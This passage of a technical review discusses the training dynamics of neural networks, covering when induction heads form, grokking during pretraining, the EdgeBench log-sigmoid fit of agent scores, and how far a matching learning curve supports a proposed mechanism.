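In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on a billion tokens of English web text. The models had 50, 125 and 350 million weights, and 2, 12 and 24 layers. They varied the context size $C$, the number of tokens in each training sequence, and the batch size $B$, the number of sequences in each update. They added six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, which others had already trained.

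To detect induction heads, the researchers gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly each token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first. This score stays low at first and then rises abruptly. They fitted three straight segments to the score curve of the highest-scoring head and took the first bend as the time when the induction head formed.

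With contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, no induction heads formed. For the other 35 models, the number of updates before formation was approximately

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad e^{13.26}\approx 574{,}000.$$

Each update processes $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens seen by then is

$$UBC=e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

For the Pythia models, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens.

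The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy because both numbers contain the factor $BC$, which is known in advance and varies about 4,000-fold. Predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit is a better test, and there the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance on a logarithmic scale.

Aoyama and colleagues also repeated six settings with three random starts each. The typical results show where the formula is least accurate:

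| Batch size | Context size | Updates before formation | Updates according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 |

Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens cut the number of updates by only about a tenth, whereas the formula gives a 35% reduction. The benefit of larger batches also levels off. The exponents are therefore averages over curves that flatten, and extrapolating them to much longer contexts would be risky.

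The exponents also depend on how one defines formation. If formation is when the model's accuracy on repeated sequences starts to rise, the exponents are 0.59 for batch size and 0.80 for context size. The formula has no term for the learning rate, which was 0.0005 in all the models the group trained, so the constant 574,000 probably isn't universal.

Model size had no detectable effect on when the heads formed ($p=0.97$). The confidence interval is consistent with a model ten times larger forming them anywhere from about 26% sooner to 33% later, but it rules out a strong effect. This fits the theory of Muşat and colleagues, in which the same nineteen numbers describe a network of any width.

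This prediction is harder to reconcile with the results of Baherwani and colleagues, in which some small Pythia models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. The mismatch may arise partly because an induction head can start to form long before a model gives the repeated token a high probability.

### Which repetitions matter

An induction head helps predict text only if pairs of words recur. Aoyama and colleagues measured this recurrence with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In "Mary Smith met John and Mary Smith left", two of the eight words are repeats, so the frequency is 25%. The second "Mary" is again followed by "Smith", but the second "Smith" is followed by "left" instead of "met", so the reliability is 50%.

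They trained 60 models on artificial text that had the word-pair statistics of real text but controlled amounts of repetition. Induction heads formed only above a fairly sharp boundary, approximately

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

The required reliability is about 20% if half of the tokens are repeats and about 89% if only one in a hundred is.

The boundary doesn't carry over directly to natural text. In the group's web text, 64-token sequences have an average frequency of 17% and a reliability of 7%. At that frequency, the formula requires a reliability of about 30% for induction heads to form, yet models trained on these sequences formed them, though they were weaker than with longer contexts. This is possibly because the artificial text applied the same repetition rates to every word, whereas in real text some words, such as names, may recur in the same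 pairs much more reliably than average.

Repetition alone was not enough either. When each token in the underlying word statistics was independent of the one before it, the attention measure detected no heads, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%, although other measures showed some copying. Near the boundary, heads formed only when word frequencies were inversely proportional to rank and words also fell into categories whose members had similar successors. Aoyama and colleagues relate this to earlier findings by Reddy and others that skewed word frequencies favour in-context learning.

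### Longer contexts: later or sooner?

The small models predict that longer contexts delay in-context learning, whereas in text they bring induction heads forward. To compare the laws, we can calculate what each implies for a doubling of the context. The small models assume a fixed number of sequences per update, so a doubled context also doubles the tokens in each update:

| Source | Training signal | Updates needed | Tokens seen |
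|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Reddy | One matching item, loss on its label | × 2 | × 4 |
| Muşat and colleagues | One matching pair, loss on its label | × 4 | × 8 |
| Zucchet and colleagues, toy model | One relevant token, loss on one output | × 2 | × 4 |
| Zucchet and colleagues, measured recall | One matching pair, loss on its second token | × 4.8 | × 9.5 |
| Gibson and colleagues, from 256 to 512 states | Markov chain, loss on the last state | × 1.8 | × 3.6 |
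| Gibson and colleagues, from 256 to 512 states | Markov chain, loss on every state | × 1.6 | × 3.2 |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Text, loss on every token | × 0.65 | × 1.3 |

Measuring in tokens seen removes the contradiction in sign, because every law then gives a delay. It does not explain why the delay is much smaller in text.

One reason for the difference is the number of useful matches. In the item-label and recall tasks, a longer sequence adds distractors but no more copies of the right answer, whereas longer text adds both. The averages for the web text imply roughly one repeated pair in a 64-token sequence and about 65 in a 1,024-token sequence. In the toy model by Zucchet and colleagues, the wait is proportional to sequence length divided by the number of relevant tokens, so length would have no effect if both grew at the same rate. Muşat and colleagues likewise suggest that clusters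 of related items shorten the effective context.

Aoyama and colleagues tested repetition separately by selecting passages of 64 tokens with and without repeated pairs. More repetition clearly made the score rise more steeply once the heads had started to form. The heads also tended to form earlier with more repetition, but this trend was not statistically significant, so repetition may affect the timing less than the toy model implies.

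A second reason is that language models learn from every token, so doubling the context doubles the number of predictions in an update and makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Gradient flow has no such noise, so under it the batch size should make no difference. But in text, at a context of 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch from 16 to 128 sequences cut the number of updates from 3,200 to 970, which none of the small models' laws can account for.

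Noise doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If only the number of tokens per update mattered, batch size and context size would have the same exponent. But according to the fitted formula, doubling the context while halving the batch reduces the number of updates by 16%. The six repeated settings give exponents of 0.47 for batch size and 0.59 for context size, which makes the reduction only 8%. The small models would all predict an increase in the number of updates.

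Gibson and colleagues' law holds for gradient descent with relative positions. It also leaves out the effects of the more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings that language models typically use.

The delay that the small models predict may still appear in text at longer context lengths. In runs with a batch size of 128, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the heads might form later again at the largest context sizes, up to 4,096 tokens. They suggest that the benefits of more tokens and more repetition level off while finding the right match keeps getting harder, but caution that the reversal might not be systematic. One could test this by lengthening the context while keeping the number of predictions per update and the number of matches per token fixed.

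### Two parts of one ability

Induction heads copy tokens, but working out a task from examples may require more than copying. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained small transformers on sequences that switched between several series of vectors, with a label marking each switch. When a label returned, the network had to resume the corresponding series where it had stopped.

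The network learned to continue a resumed series early in training, but learned to predict its first vector later and abruptly. When the researchers swapped the label for that of another series, the first prediction followed the wrong label, but later predictions barely changed. The network used the label to start a series, then identified the series from its vectors. When the researchers cut the network down to the connections each step needed, they found a circuit of 200 connections for the first vector and one of 40 for the second, with none in common.

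They then looked for the same gap in checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. The prompt contained two examples of English-to-Spanish translation with the arbitrary labels "X:" and "Y:". Accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped at around 50,000 training steps, while accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. When the labels were "English:" and "Spanish:", the gap disappeared. So before the jump, the model could already start a translation but could not yet infer from the examples that the task was translation.

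At about four million tokens per step, 50,000 steps are roughly 200 billion tokens. Induction heads normally form within the first few billion tokens, so their formation can't explain this jump. Aoyama and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt that attributes learning from a few examples to a different set of heads. An equation that correctly predicts when induction heads form might therefore not predict when a language model can infer a task.

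The OLMo experiment does not test an equation, and each point on its curves comes from 100 prompts. Daniels and colleagues did not trace circuits in OLMo, so timing is the only evidence for separate mechanisms in that model. In their toy task, larger networks gained both abilities after fewer training examples, unlike induction heads in models trained on text. The ability to start a series appeared at a similar training loss in all but the smallest network.

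### Grokking and fading during pretraining

Pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a large body of text, differs from the usual conditions for grokking because the model sees most passages only about once. In Bordelon and colleagues' model of delayed feature learning, the gap between training and test loss disappears when the data are always new. Any grokking in pretraining would therefore have to take a different form.

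Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They then paired groups of training passages with the most similar groups of test questions.

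In the mathematics groups that Li and colleagues show, test accuracy rose some time after the loss on the matching passages had settled. The delay was longer for passages that the model memorised later. They call this local grokking, because it happens at different times for different data.

The resemblance to grokking is weaker than it appears from the curves. The researchers mainly studied questions that the model answered correctly and consistently by the end of training, and grouped them by when it began to do so. Each group's accuracy must therefore rise around that time, even if the model improves gradually overall. The loss and the test scores also measure performance on different tasks, so a lag between them need not mean that the model memorised first and found a general solution later. A model can even have a low loss on a passage it hasn't yet seen, which is already a kind of generalisation.

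The study did find that OLMoE's routing keeps changing after the loss has settled. OLMoE sends each token through only a few of the subnetworks, called experts, in each layer. Over training, the routes for different passages became more similar, and the choice of experts became more consistent from one layer to the next. Both measures correlated strongly with test scores. They could serve as order parameters, but Li and colleagues give no equation for how they change. Their theory relates the routes to a bound on test error in a one-layer model and doesn't predict the delay. Testing the weight-decay account would require several pretraining runs with different amounts of decay, to see whether the delay is proportional to $1/\lambda$.

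There is even less evidence on whether in-context learning fades. Singh and colleagues came closest to text when they replaced images with word vectors from language models, but their network still learned from labelled sequences. No one appears to have tested any of the four explanations of fading on a model trained on ordinary text. Aoyama and colleagues stopped training their models at a billion tokens, which is early by modern pretraining standards.

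The explanations suggest that in models trained on text, in-context learning should fade for some information but not all. New documents keep introducing unfamiliar names and phrases, which a model can't recall from its weights, so copying them from the context remains useful. For facts that recur throughout the training data, the model could gradually come to rely on its weights instead. One could test this by giving successive checkpoints passages that contradict both well-known and obscure facts. If the model does come to rely on its weights, later checkpoints should follow the passage less often for well-known facts, with little change for obscure ones.

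## When does matching a learning curve support the proposed mechanism?

Few of these models have been tested on a language model trained on text, so the evidence for them is mostly how well they match small networks. A match supports the proposed mechanism less when many other mechanisms would have produced the same curve.

### One equation from two mechanisms

In the two-weight network, let $x=ab/s$ be the fraction of the target that the network has learned. With equal weights, $x$ obeys the logistic equation

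$$\frac{dx}{dt}=2s\,x(1-x).$$

Now suppose that an ability consists of many small skills and that each one helps the network to learn the others. If all the skills are about equally related, the rate of learning is proportional to the share already learned, $x$, times the share still missing, $1-x$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\beta\,x(1-x).$$

With $\beta=2s$ the two equations are identical, so we can't distinguish the mechanisms by measuring $x$, however precisely. Varying the starting point doesn't help, because it changes the half-way time by the same amount under either mechanism.

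Only the behavior of their parts distinguishes the two mechanisms. With two multiplied weights, both weights grow smoothly, and holding one at a useful value removes the plateau. Small skills would instead switch on one by one, and cutting the links between them would stop learning altogether.

A match is also weaker evidence when the modeller was free to choose more constants. A logistic curve has a height, a midpoint and a steepness, and a modeller who fits all three can match almost any symmetrical S-curve. In the two-weight network, the target and the starting weights determine all three. A modeller who measures the target and starting weights beforehand and predicts the curve correctly has much better evidence for the mechanism than one who fits the three constants afterwards.

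### A fit that came before its explanation

In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed research group gave five language models 134 long tasks, including software projects, scientific problems and formal proofs. The models worked as agents, which means that they ran code, submitted their work and used the feedback to improve it, for 12 hours per attempt. They learned in context, without any change to their weights. Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far closely followed

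$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the highest attainable score, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time needed to reach half of it and $\beta$ sets the steepness. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time, or log-sigmoid. It explained at least 99.7% of the variance for every model. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the scores up to hour 12 with a typical error of less than one point out of 100.

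The group tried this formula because other researchers had already used it for the benchmark scores of ever larger models. It then proposed a mechanism in which each task is a network of small achievements, and completing one makes related ones easier, which gives the factor $x(1-x)$. To replace time with its logarithm, the group also assumed that each further level of difficulty multiplies the searching an agent has to do.

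The fit gives this mechanism little support, because other S-curves did almost as well:

| Curve | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Straight line in the logarithm of time | 0.717 |

The scores rule out the straight line but barely distinguish between the S-curves. *EdgeBench* acknowledges this and prefers the log-sigmoid because of its mechanism, so that preference can't also count as evidence for the mechanism.

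On 17 tasks, one model scored 43.0 in continuous 12-hour runs, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. This independent evidence suggests that accumulated experience helps beyond the luck of many tries, but it doesn't show that progress is proportional to $x(1-x)$.

The average curve would also be an exact log-sigmoid if agents solved each task in a single jump, with no spreading, and the jump times followed a log-logistic distribution across tasks. Many of the individual curves do have long plateaus and abrupt breakthroughs. A direct test of spreading would be to give an agent one finished part of a task and see whether it completes the related parts sooner.

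### Power laws and delays

*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) finds the same problem with power laws, since different processes can produce the same exponent. Suppose a learner masters each situation the first time it meets it, and the $k$th most common situation occurs with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The share of situations it hasn't mastered then falls as a power law with exponent $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, as the loss does in the model of separate skills. Gradient descent on a fixed set of patterns gives the same exponent if the strengths of the patterns follow the same power law, even when every example is equally common. Averaging many exponential curves also gives a power law if their rates follow a gamma distribution. The exponent depends on the shape of that distribution, so it can also equal $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

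Novikov concludes that no one can judge a learner's internal structure from its learning curve. A curve can't confirm a structure, but it can rule some out. For example, Novikov proves that under constant conditions, performance never falls in a general model of learning without forgetting, so no model of that kind can explain the fading of in-context learning.

A long delay is just as ambiguous. In the earlier example of Gning and Dohmatob's core-and-nuisance model, doubling the signal and reducing the starting contribution from 0.1 to 0.0025 leaves the delay almost unchanged. The change would show only in the steepness of the later rise.

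Xu and colleagues cite evidence that Recursive Feature Machines also grok modular arithmetic, although they are not neural networks and don't use gradient descent. Gradient flow therefore can't be essential to every case of grokking. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports "fake grokking", in which a transformer's performance shows the delayed rise but the expected generalising circuit doesn't form.

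### Four grades of evidence

We can sort the tests of a model into four grades:

1. **Shape.** The model reproduces the curve.
2. **Number.** The model predicts a number or an exponent that the researchers did not use to fit it.
3. **Parts.** Researchers find the model's variables inside a trained network, and these behave as the equations imply.
4. **Intervention.** Researchers change the thing that the model treats as the cause and get the predicted result.

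Changing an ordinary setting, such as the learning rate or context length, counts here as a test of a numerical prediction, because rival models usually include the same setting. The grades are not a strict ranking, since a precise, correct prediction that no rival model makes can be better evidence than an intervention that confirms only the direction of an effect.

A model's grade depends only on tests on networks other than the simplified one its equations describe. Simulating the equations or that simplified network checks only the mathematics. The induction-head model by Muşat and colleagues, discussed below, is the one partial exception. Its evidence comes from a simplified transformer, though one that can vary in more ways than the three-variable equations allow.

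| Model | Proposed by | Strongest test | Fitted | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that multiply each other | Saxe and colleagues | Escape times of nonlinear networks at new starting scales | One constant for each number of small layers | Number |
| Falling weight norm | Truong and colleagues | Delays in 26 runs with new learning rates and weight decay, average error 17.7% | Two constants | Number, but the clamp experiment contradicts it |
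| Circuit efficiency | Varma and colleagues | Networks that had grokked went back to memorising on less data | None | Intervention |
| Growing margin | Schiffman | Delay proportional to $\lambda^{-0.95}$, predicted $\lambda^{-1}$ | None for the exponent | Number |
| Evenly spaced numbers | Liu, Kitouni and colleagues | Sharp change in the trained embeddings at about 40% of the data | None | Number and parts |
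| Linear student | Levi and colleagues | Approximate losses of a small nonlinear network | None in the linear case | Shape |
| Late feature learning | Kumar and colleagues | Changing the output scale removed the delay | None | Intervention |
| Core and nuisance features | Gning and Dohmatob | Tests on the model itself | None | None yet |
| Separate skills | Nam and colleagues | Times at which five skills appeared | One constant for each resource | Number |
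| Competing skills | Liu, Liu and colleagues | Dividing the network let a rare skill keep pace with a common one | None for this test | Intervention |
| Nested attention strengths | Reddy | Learning became unreliable with equally many labels and pairs | None | Intervention |
| Product of three parts | Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues in 2024 | Clamping parts of an induction head removed the plateau | The number of parts, chosen afterwards | Intervention |
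| Induction head in three variables | Muşat and colleagues | Three of nineteen strengths grew large and matched the parts of the head | None | Parts, in a simplified transformer |
| Search for one token | Zucchet and colleagues | Repetition brought the jump forward, but the predicted exponents failed | None | Intervention |
| Race between memory and attention | Nguyen and Reddy | Threshold proportional to $N^{1.41}$, predicted $N^{1.43}$ | One exponent, measured in separate networks | Number |
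| Penalty on attention | Nguyen and Reddy | Stronger decay on attention made in-context learning fade sooner | None | Intervention |
| Competing circuits | Gibson and colleagues | Slowing one circuit moved the threshold in favour of the other | None for the direction | Parts and intervention |
| Strategies that share a layer | Singh and colleagues | In-context learning lasted when an example was identical to the query | All constants, chosen by hand | Intervention |
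| Fit against complexity | Wurgaft and colleagues | Outputs left out of the fit, 97% of the variance explained for regression | Three constants | Number |
| Unfinished memorising | Turnbull and Simon | Removing kurtosis kept a transformer generalising | None | Intervention |

The interventions in the table confirmed the direction of an effect or a change in the shape of a curve, but none tested a prediction of the effect's size. Gibson and colleagues, for example, had no formula for how far the threshold should move. The experiment that clamped the weight norm did measure the size of the effect, but no theory had predicted it.

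Predicting the size of an effect would help because rival models often predict the same direction. The product model could be tested this way, since it implies how much supplying one factor should shorten the plateau. Researchers could measure the starting strengths of an induction head's parts and calculate the expected plateau lengths before clamping one part.

### Exponents that rivals share

An exponent that matches the data supports every model that predicts it. Models based on ridge regression, a falling weight norm and a growing margin all imply that the delay in grokking is proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient. Schiffman's exponent of −0.95 is therefore good evidence that weight decay controls the length of the delay, but it can't identify which of these models correctly describes what weight decay changes.

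The exponent of 1.43 in Nguyen and Reddy's model is more informative, because it is evidence against a simple capacity limit. But any race in which memorising takes time proportional to $K^{0.7}$ and in-context learning takes time proportional to $N$ would give the same exponent, so the result supports the idea of a race more than it supports their particular equations for how attention learns.

Simon and colleagues regard predicting the exponents of scaling laws in advance as a decisive test for any theory of those laws, and report that no theory can yet do this reliably in realistic settings. Even a correct prediction might not show which of two theories is right, because a theory based on how often situations occur and one based on how strong patterns are can give the same exponent. Researchers could distinguish the two theories using artificial data in which the frequencies follow one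 power law and the strengths follow another.

A formula can make accurate forecasts without describing a mechanism. The one by Aoyama and colleagues predicts fairly well when induction heads form in models trained on text, but its exponents are fitted and it doesn't explain how the heads form.

### Interventions that change several things

Weight decay is the most common intervention in research on grokking, and one of the hardest to interpret. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports that with too little decay, a network fits its training data but its test accuracy stays low, while too much decay prevents it from forming the representation it needs. Increasing decay can therefore help or harm the same network, depending on the starting level of decay. Decay also changes the weight norm, the relative size of the updates and sometimes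 the numerical accuracy, so any of these could cause a change in the delay before test accuracy rises.

One remedy is to vary the suspected side effect separately. Truong and colleagues combined several clamped norms with several learning rates and showed that the relative size of the updates couldn't explain all of the effect. Another is to act on a smaller part of the network. Gibson and colleagues reduced the gradient of one attention pattern, which leaves far fewer other explanations than changing the decay on every weight.

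An intervention can also give a clear result in only one kind of network. The clamp experiment, for example, had a much weaker effect in transformers with LayerNorm. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* cites a 2026 survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola, which found that support for existing explanations of grokking is uneven across tasks, architectures and training settings.

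### Variables chosen after the run

A network has so many weights that some statistic of them will probably follow any given curve. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) show this with a parody in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They rounded a network's weights and counted how many were prime. The count closely tracked test performance in an example of grokking and in an example of double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. They don't believe prime numbers have anything to do with either phenomenon, and expect that a training method designed to control the number of primes would be a dead end.

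The same danger exists with more sensible variables. The weight norm at which networks grokked in free training looked like a threshold until Truong and colleagues held it fixed at other values. Nanda and colleagues also chose their five frequencies after training had finished, but these have much better support than the prime numbers because they are part of a method of addition that the network demonstrably uses.

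It is fairer to choose the variable on one set of runs, fix its definition and then apply it to new runs. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, in which researchers record a hypothesis and its test before they see the results. This should be easier in deep learning than in most sciences because, as Simon and colleagues point out, researchers know the equations of training exactly and can record every weight and gradient.

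### How it could happen and how it did

Philosophers of science distinguish between explaining how something could have happened and explaining how it actually did. A how-possibly explanation, an idea William Dray introduced in 1957, removes a reason for thinking an event was impossible, without showing that it came about in that way. A how-actually explanation also needs evidence that the proposed causes were present and produced the event.

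A model that matches only the shape of a curve is a how-possibly explanation, meaning it describes a mechanism that could produce the curve. *EdgeBench* presents its derivation this way, as a sufficient mechanism but not the only possible one. To show that a mechanism actually produces the curve, researchers have to find its parts in the network and change them. The answer can differ between networks. If changing the output scale removes the delay in one network, slow feature learning may be the actual cause there, but it is still only a possible cause in a network that nobody has tested.

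How-possibly explanations can still refute a claim that something is necessary, because one counterexample is enough. The linear student shows that a late jump in accuracy doesn't require a network to discover a representation. Kernel machines show that in-context learning can rise and fall without competing circuits. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) defend their simple models partly on these grounds in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*. If a model made only of multiplied layers shows a phenomenon, there is less reason to attribute that phenomenon to nonlinearities or to something special about the data.

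### Is the phenomenon worth explaining?

Jeffares and van der Schaar raise a different objection, which would apply even if the proposed mechanism were correct. They argue that grokking, double descent and similar puzzles rarely occur in practical applications, so an explanation that covers only the puzzle has little value. In 2024, 389 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences mentioned at least one of the three phenomena they discuss. They think most of the useful results of such research have been by-products, such as a more stable way of computing a network's output probabilities.

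They want researchers to keep studying these phenomena and use them as difficult test cases for broad theories, instead of inventing a separate explanation for each. Double descent was useful in this way because it challenged the general belief that making a model more complex must eventually worsen its predictions. They respond to the objection that nobody can know in advance which research will be useful by arguing that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one.

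The evidence on how often grokking occurs is mixed. Jeffares and van der Schaar write that attempts to observe ordinary grokking in realistic settings had failed, and that outside small algorithmic tasks researchers had to use unusually large starting weights to produce it. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) cites reports of grokking in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Li and colleagues describe a local form of grokking during language model pretraining, though their evidence could have other explanations.

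Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for grokking in grammar. They compared test sentences whose critical phrase had appeared in a stretch of the pretraining text with test sentences whose critical phrase had not. For five grammatical phenomena, the model generalised to the unseen phrases only after a delay. This comparison is closer to the original meaning of grokking than one between a training loss and scores on a separate benchmark, but it doesn't show that the delay has the same cause as in modular arithmetic.

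Waiting for grokking may not be worthwhile, even where it occurs. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* found that with enough training examples that combine facts, models performed just as well if training stopped once they had fitted the training data. Grokking helped mainly when such examples were scarce. It often took more than a million steps and transferred poorly to new facts.

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic about small models, which they compare to the hydrogen atom and the harmonic oscillator. Physicists can solve both of those systems exactly, and learned from them what to look for in more complicated ones. Simon and colleagues expect a general theory of training to develop from such simple cases, and argue that parts of it are already useful. For example, engineers can use the theory of very wide networks to choose a learning rate on a small model and apply it to a much larger one.

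They also concede that each solvable nonlinear model captures only part of what networks do, and that no common framework yet connects these models. A model's assumptions about how a network behaves should eventually follow from the basic equations of training, and models with an assumed form don't yet meet that requirement. They expect that a theory suited to realistic networks will fail in many small, specially constructed cases. If so, an excellent account of modular addition might contribute little to that theory.

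The two positions agree that a theory should make predictions that hold outside the setting in which it was developed. The lazy-to-rich account of grokking does well by this standard, because its distinction between fixed and changing features comes from the general theory of wide networks, and grokking is one place to test it. Gibson and colleagues see their two thresholds as similarly general, because recent work on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, also describes early generalisation, later memorisation and a separate limit beyond which memorisation disappears.

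The objection about practical relevance is weakest for in-context learning, because language models use it constantly and induction heads form in models trained on ordinary text. The open question is whether the proposed mechanism is the right one for those models. Researchers could test it on text by running clamping experiments on models they can already download.
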